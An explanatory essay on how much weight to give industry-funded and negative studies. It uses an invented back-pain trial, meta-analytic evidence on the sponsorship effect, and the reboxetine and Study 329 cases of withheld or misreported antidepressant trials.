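# Discounting industry-funded evidence: how much weight negative and sponsor-funded studies deserve

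## What it means to give a study more or less weight

Industry-funded research is paid for by a company, the sponsor, that makes or sells the product being studied. It supplies a large part of the evidence on medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals, and lately on AI systems. The sponsor gains or loses by the result, and results tend to favour sponsors. In drug and device research, company-funded studies have favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies, according to *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. This difference is called the sponsorship effect. Some readers respond by trusting sponsors' studies less. Others go further and give extra credit to studies with unfavourable results for the product, or to studies that a rival firm paid for. People use "giving weight" to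 a study to mean several different operations, and it helps to distinguish them before asking whether either habit is sound.

Suppose a company has a new pill for chronic back pain, and two teams test it against a placebo, a dummy pill. After twelve weeks, the patients rate their pain on a 100-point scale. In a trial of 400 patients funded by the company, those on the drug end up 6 points better off than those on placebo. In a trial of 100 patients funded by a public health agency, the difference is 1 point. The company announces that the drug works, and a newspaper reports that independent researchers found it doesn't. A doctor who wants to draw a conclusion has to decide how much weight to give each trial.

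Funding might explain the gap between the two trials, but they also differ in size. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two such trials of the same drug about one time in four.

### How reviewers combine trials

Both are randomised trials, meaning a random draw decides who gets the drug. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* that this prevents systematic differences between the groups at the start, if nobody can foresee the next draw. Doctors who could choose might give the new drug to patients who were going to recover anyway. The comparator is whatever the other group receives. Here it is a placebo, but it could be an older painkiller. Almost any drug looks good against a weak enough comparator, such as an older painkiller given at too low a dose.

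The effect size is the measured difference between the groups. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary, so they can compare trials that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the company found an effect of 0.3 and the agency found one of 0.05.

Some difference would turn up by luck even if the drug did nothing. By convention, a result is statistically significant if luck alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. Luck alone would produce the company's 6 points or more about 3 times in 1,000, and the agency's 1 point or more about 80 times in 100. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The company's runs from 2 to 10 points. The agency's runs from −7 to 9, which includes the company's 6. A minus sign means that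 patients on the drug did worse.

A reviewer who wants one answer from both trials does a systematic review, which Chandler, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, describe as an attempt to collect all the evidence that meets criteria fixed in advance. Many such reviews include a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the results. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out the usual method, a weighted average in which each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The standard error measures how much a result would bounce around if the team ran the same study again and again. It is 2 points for the company trial and 4 for the agency trial, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and in the simplest version of the method the pooled effect is

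(6 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 5 points.

The company trial has four times the patients and gets four times the weight. Who paid does not enter the formula.

Precision, though, only protects against chance. Bias is systematic error. If a flaw in the design pushes results upward, repeating the study gives the wrong answer on average, and enrolling more patients narrows the interval around the wrong number. Higgins and colleagues point out that reviewers can rarely tell how much bias a given study contains, but they can judge the risk of bias from its methods. They can check whether staff could foresee the treatment assignments, whether patients knew which pill they had, how many dropped out, and whether the report covers every outcome the team planned to measure.

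A sponsor's stake in a study creates a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines this as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as sound research. The conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgement is affected. The company's researchers have a conflict of interest, but the 6 points may still be correct.

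This leaves two ways to weigh the company trial. Method-based assessment looks at design, conduct, data and reporting, regardless of who paid. A funder-based discount reduces the trial's weight further because of who paid, even if the methods have no faults. Cochrane requires its reviewers to judge risk of bias. Separately, it encourages them to consider whether a trial raises "notable concern about conflicts of interest" and to check whether such trials give different results.

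### Three things that "discounting" can mean

Discounting a study can mean lowering the probability that its result is true. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 80 of 100 well-sized trials of painkillers that work come out significant, and 5 of 100 such trials of painkillers that do nothing also do, a significant result is 80/5 = 16 times more probable if the painkiller works. Multiplying this ratio by the starting odds gives the new odds, a rule that Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, gives for the ratio's more general form, the Bayes factor. A reader who thinks that one painkiller in five works starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a significant trial moves those odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

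Suppose the reader suspects that companies can get significant results from useless drugs, so that 20 in 100 such drugs pass instead of 5. The ratio falls to 80/20 = 4, the odds become even, and the probability drops from 80% to 50%. This calculation does not cover how much the drug helps if it does help.

Giving a study less weight can also mean shrinking its estimated effect. A reader who accepts that the drug may work, but thinks company trials overstate the effect by, say, 2 points, would count a reported 6-point effect as 4. Other readers leave the study out entirely, or keep it but reduce its weight in the average. These approaches give quite different answers for the invented pair of studies.

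| What the reader does with the company trial | Pooled effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 5.0 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| Takes 2 points off its result | 3.4 | −0.1 to 6.9 |
| Halves its weight | 4.3 | −0.2 to 8.9 |
| Leaves it out | 1.0 | −6.8 to 8.8 |

Halving the weight, which is probably what most people mean by giving a study less weight, reduces the effect of the study's bias but doesn't remove it. If the company's result is badly inflated and the truth is 1 point, an average of 4.3 is still badly wrong. Higgins and colleagues advise against weighting studies by their validity for this reason, and because nobody has an empirical basis for choosing the weights. They agree that studies at high risk of bias should, broadly speaking, count for less, but they recommend restricting the analysis to the sounder studies or showing the sounder and weaker ones separately.

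Shrinking the estimate deals with the bias directly but requires a figure for its size. Leaving the trial out requires no figure, but it removes four-fifths of the patients. The remaining data, shown in the bottom row, fit anything from a substantial benefit to a substantial harm, so they don't show that the drug is useless.

### Why leaving sponsors out is rarely possible

In practice, there is often no agency trial to use instead. Firms pay for so much research largely because the law requires it. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to show in "adequate and well-controlled" trials that it works, and few others have a reason to pay for those trials. The median cost of an industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large late-stage kind, is $21.4 million, according to one estimate in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols.

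Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked up the registered studies of every new drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Industry sponsored 44.6% of the studies for the 2016 drugs and 80.4% for the 2024 drugs. Of the 2024 approvals, 69.4% rested on a single trial. Giving such a trial no weight because the drug's maker paid for it would remove the case for the drug, along with most of what is known about its failings.

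The share of trials funded by industry varies by field and by stage of research. Industry funded 36% of the neurology and psychiatry drug trials in *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* (2026), but 60–79% of those in phases 1 to 3, the stages that lead up to approval. For Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid or tau, two proteins that build up in the brain, industry funded 68 of the 71 trials between 2007 and 2024, according to *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics* (2025).

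Public money doesn't fill the gap, partly because public funders tend to ask other questions. SWOG's *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* (2026) reports that Joseph Unger's team sorted 11,681 American cancer trials by lead sponsor and found that industry led 81.9% of them. The federal trials were more likely to test lower doses, combinations of drugs with surgery and radiation, or treatments for childhood cancers. Two trials of the same drug against the same comparator under different funders, as in the invented case, are fairly rare.

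### What a negative result can mean

The agency trial is a negative study, meaning one that does not find the benefit the product's maker hoped for, or that finds a harm the maker hoped was absent. Negative results can mean very different things.

The agency has a null result, a difference too small for a trial of that size to distinguish from chance. The newspaper reported this as "the drug doesn't work", and Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers make the same mistake with non-significant results. A trial of 100 patients would give a non-significant result about 76 times in 100 if the drug had a true benefit of 5 points, and 95 times in 100 if it did nothing. A null result by itself is therefore only 95/76 = 1.25 times as probable if the drug is useless as if it is worth 5 points. Halsey cites a proposal to call a ratio of 8 moderately strong evidence for no effect and a ratio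 of 32 strong evidence, both far above the agency's 1.25.

To provide evidence of no effect, researchers have to name in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the data rule out anything that large in either direction. This is an equivalence test, which in practice means checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits between −5 and 5. The agency's interval runs from about −6 to 8, so the question stays open. With 400 patients and the same 1-point difference, the interval would have run from about −2 to 4, and the newspaper would have been right for practical purposes.

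Evidence of harm requires patients on the drug to do worse than patients on placebo, either in their pain or in some side effect, by more than chance would explain.

In safety research, a null result favours the sponsor. A pesticide maker testing for toxicity hopes to find no significant difference, and testing very few animals makes that result more likely. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that count a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat are non-significant, because small enough samples can virtually always produce that outcome. A rule that gave null results extra weight just for being null would favour the least sensitive safety studies, including those that sponsors run.

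### Two proposals, and the gap between them

The first habit described at the outset amounts to giving sponsor-funded studies less weight because of who paid for them. The second would give more weight to negative studies and to competitor-funded studies, where a firm pays for a study of a rival's product. People often do both, as if any weight taken from one study had to be given to another.

Halving the company trial's weight in a weighted average raises the agency trial's share from a fifth to a third. This doesn't make the agency trial stronger evidence, though it may seem to, because the trial has no more patients than before and its own confidence interval is just as wide. Doubling the agency trial's weight outright would treat it as if 200 people had taken part instead of 100.

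Suspicion of the company lowered the likelihood ratio for its trial by raising the reader's estimate of how often useless drugs pass company trials. The strength of a negative result depends instead on how often good drugs fail the trial in question, and the company's conduct doesn't affect how often a small agency trial misses a real benefit.

The two proposals conflict when a competitor funds the study. The reason for doubting the company trial was its funder's stake in the result. A rival has a stake in the opposite result, so a reader who applied the first proposal evenly would also give the rival's unfavourable study less weight.

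The second proposal therefore needs its own premises. One candidate is publication bias, which arises when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. If negative studies tend to go unpublished, each published one may represent others that never appeared. Another premise applies when a sponsor publishes a finding against its own interest, since the sponsor had a strong reason to withhold it. Neither premise justifies giving a study more weight merely because it is negative or because a competitor paid for it.

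## How far results follow the sponsor, and why

The argument for giving sponsors' studies less weight starts from the sponsorship effect, the difference in results between sponsored studies and others. That difference doesn't show which group is wrong. Suppose company trials of a painkiller find an average benefit of 6 points and other trials find 3. The company trials may overstate the benefit, the other trials may understate it, or both may be right because they tested different doses in different patients.

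When independent and company trials disagree, the independent ones could be in error, since company trials are in some respects better run. Hughes and colleagues surveyed trials in three major medical journals, and Guyatt of McMaster University discusses their survey in a commentary. Industry-funded trials more often used blinding, which keeps patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment, and more often posted their results in a public registry.

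### Counting favourable results

For their Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with other studies. They estimated the sponsorship effect as a risk ratio of 1.27, which means that if 60 in 100 other studies have favourable results, about 76 in 100 industry studies do.

| What industry studies had more or less often than others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
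|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion. The other differences are moderate on average, though some individual comparisons found much larger ones. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered trials of five drug classes, in which 85% of industry-sponsored trials and 50% of government-sponsored trials had favourable outcomes. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, the figure was 85% if industry had contributed and 62% if not.

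Lundh and colleagues also checked whether industry studies had weaker methods. They found no difference in how researchers generated the random sequence, concealed it from staff, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report, and industry studies did better on blinding. They concluded that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain the industry bias. This is a problem for method-based assessment, because a reviewer using the standard items would rate the two groups about equally even though their results differ.

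A count of favourable results can't establish bias, however. If "favourable" means statistically significant, as it commonly does, the count depends on the size of the trials. A drug with a true effect of 5 points on the back-pain scale would give a significant result in about 71 of 100 trials with 400 patients each, but in only about 24 of 100 trials with 100 patients each. If companies ran the large trials and universities the small ones, industry trials would be favourable nearly three times as often without any bias. Companies may also test better drugs. Effect sizes would be more informative than counts, but the nineteen papers that included them reported them too differently for the reviewers to pool.

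### The same two drugs under different funders

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Oostrom avoided much of this by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. She started from two large reviews of antidepressants and antipsychotics that had collected 732 double-blind randomised trials. Her main analysis covers the 509 published trials with usable data. She counts a drug as sponsored in a trial if its maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed an author or appeared in the authors' declarations of interest.

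Her opening example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Over the next 15 years, Wyeth paid for trials that compared it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's bestseller. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence on its own, because a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight if funding made no difference.

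Oostrom compares the gap in response rates between the two treatments in each pair, because a trial that enrols easily treated patients will show high rates for both. In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression scores at least halved, compared with 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 percentage points, although the second set of figures comes from a single trial, as Oostrom's *Online Appendix* shows. The effect favoured the sponsor in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that she could compare this way.

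Across all pairs, a drug did 0.17 standard deviations better when its maker sponsored the trial, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. That is about half the average advantage over placebo or the weakest treatment in the trial, which was 0.35. These standard deviations measure the spread of results across treatment groups, so they are not comparable with the 0.3 in the invented back-pain trial, which is relative to the spread across patients. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to have the best result in their trial, on a base of 39%.

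Companies may run their trials early in a drug's life, when a few lucky results can get it approved, and this could explain part of the estimate. But the estimate fell only to between 0.14 and 0.16 when Oostrom adjusted for the order of the trials or the drug's age, or left out trials from before approval. It fell further, to 0.10, when she gave larger trials more weight. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which chance could explain. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored drug, so much of her evidence compares one company's trials with another's, including trials paid for by rivals.

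### How much of the gap comes from missing trials

Oostrom also had data on 77 trials that were never published in a journal. When a drug's maker was involved, trials were considerably more likely to be published if the drug did well. The result made little difference to publication in trials without the maker's involvement. Including each of the 77 trials once in the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

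Many more trials are probably missing. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials entered in the public registry between 2006 and 2010, but her data contained results for only 23% of them, or roughly one in four. If each unpublished trial in her data represents four, the sponsorship effect falls by about 50%. If each trial in the whole sample represents four, and the missing ones resemble the 77, it falls by about 90%.

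The 90% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. To get it, she had to count each of the 77 trials 19 times, so that they outweigh the published trials by three to one. The 20% reduction doesn't require such a guess, because it uses only trials whose results she had. Publication bias clearly explains part of the sponsorship effect and may well explain most of it.

Trial design seems to matter less. Differences in size, length, dose, dropout and the kinds of patients enrolled accounted for only 4% of the effect. But the interval around that estimate is −38% to 45%, so design could still matter substantially. Oostrom also had no measure of some features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

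If missing trials cause much of the gap, the gap should shrink when trials become harder to hide. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to reject trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The estimate for registered trials is zero, but they make up only 12% of the sample, and the difference from unregistered trials is of borderline significance. A 2007 American law on reporting results also makes it hard to isolate the effect of registration. Still, a discount based on trials from the 1990s would probably be too harsh for a registered trial today.

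Oostrom argues that readers should discount sponsored results substantially, and she estimates how this would affect approvals and prescriptions. Of the 30 drugs in her sample, the FDA approved 23, or 77%. Taking 0.17 standard deviations off sponsored results would lower the predicted share to 70%, or two fewer drugs. Prescriptions would fall by 8.6% or 18%, depending on the method. These calculations assume that better trial results cause approvals and prescriptions, and that doctors and regulators don't already discount for funding. The estimated drop in approvals is probably too large, because much of the gap between sponsored and other results comes from unpublished trials, and the FDA had many antidepressant trials that journals never published.

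### A weaker effect across medicine

Psychiatric drugs may not be typical, because raters score depression by judgement, which leaves more room for error than a laboratory test does. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), which Lundh also co-wrote, covers medicine more broadly. It draws on eight meta-epidemiological studies, which compare the trials within each of many meta-analyses. Trials in the same meta-analysis address roughly the same question about the same treatment, so this method removes many of the differences that can distort simple counts. The eight studies covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials.

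The measure is a ratio of odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials show larger benefits. If a drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80 in other trials, a ratio of 0.88 means that it multiplies them by about 0.70 in commercially funded trials.

Overall, there was no clear difference (ratio 0.95, interval 0.85 to 1.06). The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), slightly in the other direction, in studies that assessed only whether a company had paid. It was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that assessed whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial, which means that trials with a high risk of funder influence exaggerated the effect by 12% on average.

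Nejstgaard and colleagues point out that this differs from theory and from earlier research, and they call for confirmation. Companies have a motive to get good results and many opportunities to do so, and earlier reviews, including Lundh's own, had found that their trials came out better. The difference may arise partly because earlier reviews compared trials of different drugs and sizes, and partly because the label "commercial" doesn't record which drug the funder sells. When two companies each pay for trials of the same two drugs, their biases can cancel out in a comparison that uses only this label. Oostrom tracks which company sells each drug, so the biases add up in her comparison.

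A reader can use the 12% figure to decide how much to shrink an estimate. By a standard conversion, it equals about 0.07 standard deviations of patients' scores, or 1.4 points on the back-pain scale. The invented company's 6-point estimate would shrink to about 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 3.4 to 5.7. Oostrom's results would justify a much larger reduction. Neither figure is reliable enough to apply mechanically to a single trial. The contrast between funding and influence also comes from comparing different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways.

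A larger project may settle whether funding matters by itself. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes COMFIT, a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding alone. If that holds up, the 2023 result for funding alone was too reassuring. The main publication is expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

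Other recent comparisons cover single fields or small samples, and their results differ. In a 2025 sample of 50 trials, *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* reports significant results in 10 of 15 industry trials and 15 of 35 investigator-initiated ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (2026) reports no significant link between sponsorship and positive results in trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth removal, although many of the trials did not report who sponsored them. López-Moreno and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies of red meat and the risk of heart disease, 66% of which had links to the meat industry. In *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, the food-policy writer Nestle (2025) presents their review as an example of results that favour the funder.

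A single field often has too few independent trials to show clearly whether results follow the sponsor. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found almost no difference in treatment estimates between industry-funded trials and others (a ratio of 1.01). But 88% of its trials had industry money, and its authors accept that they may have missed a real difference.

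### How money could change a result

If influence matters more than money, a reader should first find out how much control the funder had. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, researchers should state the funder's exact role. One of its examples is a trial in which Merck Sharp and Dohme took part in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing. Control seems to go with results that favour the drug. In the 82 trials covered by *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, results favoured the drug in 81% of those where the funder held the data and publication rights, against 63% of the rest. That comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the trials.

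Researchers' own finances may also matter. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when the principal investigators had financial ties, even after adjustment for funding source. Readers can't always see these ties or who funded a trial. In the COMFIT database, 35% of the trials had no reported funding source.

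A sponsor can affect what appears in print in several ways, and some of them are much easier to spot than others.

**Choice of drug and question.** A company that drops weak drugs early will get more favourable results from the ones it keeps, even if its trials are unbiased. Oostrom found that industry does tend to test more effective drugs. This contributes to the gap in simple counts, but it gives no reason to doubt a particular trial. Companies can be more selective in choosing which questions to test, and readers can't see which ones they avoided. Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug. Oostrom reports that the company's chief scientist described it as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

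Oostrom found that when companies tested a given drug, they chose comparators 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials of the same drug. The result of such a trial can be accurate and still mislead a doctor who wants to know whether the drug beats the best alternative. The standard items that Lundh and colleagues compared don't cover the choice of comparator, so that choice could account for some of the gap they couldn't explain. A weak comparator is also among the easiest problems to detect, because the trial's paper names the comparator and usually its dose, and a reader who knows the field can check both against ordinary practice. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, Oostrom found no clear difference in dose between sponsored and other trials.

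Researchers can measure pain in five ways and report only the two that came out well, or promote a secondary outcome to the main one. Oostrom used the same standard outcomes for every trial, so her estimate of 0.17 doesn't include the effect of this selective reporting. A reader can't detect it from the paper alone, but comparing the paper with the trial's registry entry or protocol will often reveal it, if the researchers recorded their outcomes before seeing the data.

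When analyzing a trial, the team decides which patients to exclude and how to handle missing data, and it could try several versions and keep the best. If many teams did this and stopped as soon as they reached significance, results would pile up just past the threshold. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for such a pile-up in phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on the American registry and found none (*P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*). Oostrom found weak signs of one in published psychiatric trials, with or without a sponsor. These tests would miss choices that move a result well past the threshold.

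Sponsors can often make such choices. Industry analysts worked on 47% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. Readers can check an analysis against a plan that the team published in advance, but they need the data to rerun it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that in some industry trials only the sponsor has access to the full dataset.

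Reading a single paper carefully can't reveal trials that were never published. The paper may be sound and still report the most favourable of four trials. The only remedy is to search registries for other trials of the same drug. Academics leave trials unpublished too, and on one measure companies now do better than they do. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes 326 trials whose protocols were approved in 2012. Ten years later, 21% remained unpublished. Companies had posted results in a registry for 84% of their trials, and independent investigators for 16% of theirs.

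**Favourable wording.** Authors can describe a disappointing result as a promising one, which researchers call spin. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* identifies spin in 14% of cardiovascular trials with a non-significant main result, and mentions another study that found it in 57% of abstracts. Lundh's review found lower agreement between results and conclusions in industry studies, which suggests that they contain spin more often. Spin is the easiest problem to catch because the numbers are in the same paper. A reader who uses the results tables and ignores the authors' conclusions has already avoided it, so also discounting the numbers for spin would correct for it twice.

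## Negative trials that were withheld

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's chance of publication depends on its result. Suppose the invented back-pain drug truly helps by 3 points, and its maker runs many trials of 400 patients each. A trial of that size needs a result of about 4 points to reach significance, so about 32 in 100 will be significant, and those will average 5.2 points. If only the significant trials appear in journals, a reviewer who pools them will get 5.2 points, even though every paper is accurate.

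The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the withholding of negative results the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case as a literature made up of the 5% of studies that show an effect by chance.

Two related practices change what a trial appears to show, and a search for missing trials won't catch either because the trial is still published. One is selective reporting of outcomes. Even when a trial succeeds, researchers can leave out a few weak results to make a good drug look better. The other is publishing a negative trial as if it were positive, so that the headline contradicts the result on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. They often do this by swapping one outcome for another, but they can also change the analysis and leave nothing out.

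### Twelve antidepressants in the FDA's files

Measuring publication bias requires a list of all the trials, including the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for the drugs it reviews. If a company intends to use a trial in a marketing application, it must register the trial with the agency and specify the main outcome and the analysis beforehand. Afterwards it must submit the results and the raw data, whatever they show.

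In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, a former FDA medical reviewer, and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they couldn't find one.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents trial as positive, against FDA's verdict | No article |
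|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Questionable trials were neither positive nor clearly negative. Some, for example, missed their main outcome but succeeded on several others.

The journal articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive. In 11 of the 48 apparently positive trials, the drug did not beat placebo on the main outcome. Nine of those 11 articles omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better one.

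The average effect size was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. The published trials alone average 0.37 when the FDA's numbers are used. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles reported the other trials for roughly 0.04, so finding every missing trial would have removed only part of the inflation.

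Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all its trials, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. The exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. A reader who discounted every drug by the average would have underestimated some and overestimated others.

The study can't show whether companies didn't submit the negative trials or journals rejected them. The team also excluded articles that combined several trials, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished even though they had appeared in such articles.

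### Four newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 paper's analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They called a trial transparently published if its article agreed with the FDA's verdict. All 15 positive trials met this standard, as did 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). Among the older drugs, they counted 4 of 37 negative trials (11%) as transparently published, slightly different from the 3 of 36 in the 2008 paper.

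The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. This offers only limited reassurance, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results.

Six of the eight remaining negative trials never reached a journal. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared together in a single article that reported a positive result. The article pooled the trials and handled patients who dropped out with a different method from the planned one, which made the combined result significant. With the planned method, the pooled effect was 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.28. The article gave the separate results, starting on the fifth page of its results section, but its abstract omitted them.

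Openness varied greatly between drugs. Vilazodone had two positive trials, which were published in journals, and five negative ones, which were not. Vortioxetine had nine trials, four of them negative, and all nine were published with their outcomes reported correctly. Journals were evidently willing to publish negative antidepressant trials, so it is hard to blame them for vilazodone's unpublished ones. The newer group includes only four drugs, however, so its improvement over the older group reflects the decisions of a few companies and may not hold for other kinds of medicine.

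### Reboxetine

The FDA's files are less helpful for drugs the agency rejected. Reboxetine, an antidepressant now owned by Pfizer, had been on sale in Germany and Britain since 1997, but the FDA had turned it down. When IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines, set out to review the drug, it found no reboxetine trials on the FDA's website or in any registry.

IQWiG asked Pfizer for a complete list of trials, but Pfizer repeatedly refused, according to the institute's June 2009 public statement, *Pfizer conceals study data*. The institute had found at least 16 trials through its own search, but 9 lacked key information. It could not get data on almost two-thirds of the roughly 4,600 patients, and at first concluded that no meaningful assessment was possible. Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data, but only "under massive public pressure" (IQWiG, 2010).

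Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. Seven of the trials compared remission rates on reboxetine and placebo, with remission defined as a depression score below a set threshold. The trial-by-trial results show a much larger benefit in the only one of the seven with a full journal article than in the other six. In that trial, 48% of patients on reboxetine reached remission, against 27% on placebo. In the other six combined, the figures were 42% and 41%.

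Earlier articles had described reboxetine as better than placebo and about as good as other antidepressants. When reviewers included the unpublished data, the drug was not significantly better than placebo, and it was worse than SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed class of antidepressant. The published data had overstated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%. Patients on reboxetine also had about twice the odds of stopping treatment because of side effects as those on placebo. The reviewers concluded that the drug is "ineffective and potentially harmful".

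Calling reboxetine "ineffective" claims slightly more than a null result shows. The odds of remission were 1.17 times as high on reboxetine as on placebo, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.51, which is compatible with a modest benefit. But four of the trials also included a group of patients on an SSRI. The SSRI beat placebo in those trials while reboxetine did not, so the trials were evidently able to detect an effective antidepressant.

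Judging each study by its methods or its funding would not have exposed the problem. Eyding and colleagues judged the methods good, with a low risk of bias in the design of all but one trial, so a reader assessing the methods of the published papers would have found little to object to. Drug companies paid for all 13 trials, and the same company funded the trials that overturned the favourable verdict and most of those that had supported it. A reader who disregarded company-funded trials would therefore have had none left.

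### Study 329

Study 329, a negative trial of paroxetine (Paxil), was published as positive. The drug's maker, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial in the 1990s with 275 depressed adolescents, who took paroxetine, placebo, or the older drug imipramine for eight weeks. A 2001 article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

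Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol, which named two main outcomes and six secondary ones. Paroxetine showed no significant benefit on any of them. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was well below the 4 points that the protocol had set as large enough to matter to patients. The only significant results in the 2001 article were for four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company's internal report described these as part of an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan but never got it.

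The reanalysts worked under an initiative called RIAT, for "restoring invisible and abandoned trials". Its members ask a trial's funder to correct a misleading publication, and independent researchers may publish their own version if the funder doesn't. GSK did not offer a correction and maintained that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The company's internal report was already public, and after negotiation GSK also provided about 77,000 pages of case report forms, the records that clinics had kept on each patient. The reanalysts could read these only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that they checked the forms of just 93 patients.

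Those forms contained 23 adverse events in the paroxetine group that the company's listings had missed, 12 of them psychiatric. The company had also coded suicidal behaviour under the heading "emotional lability". The reanalysis reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine than on placebo.

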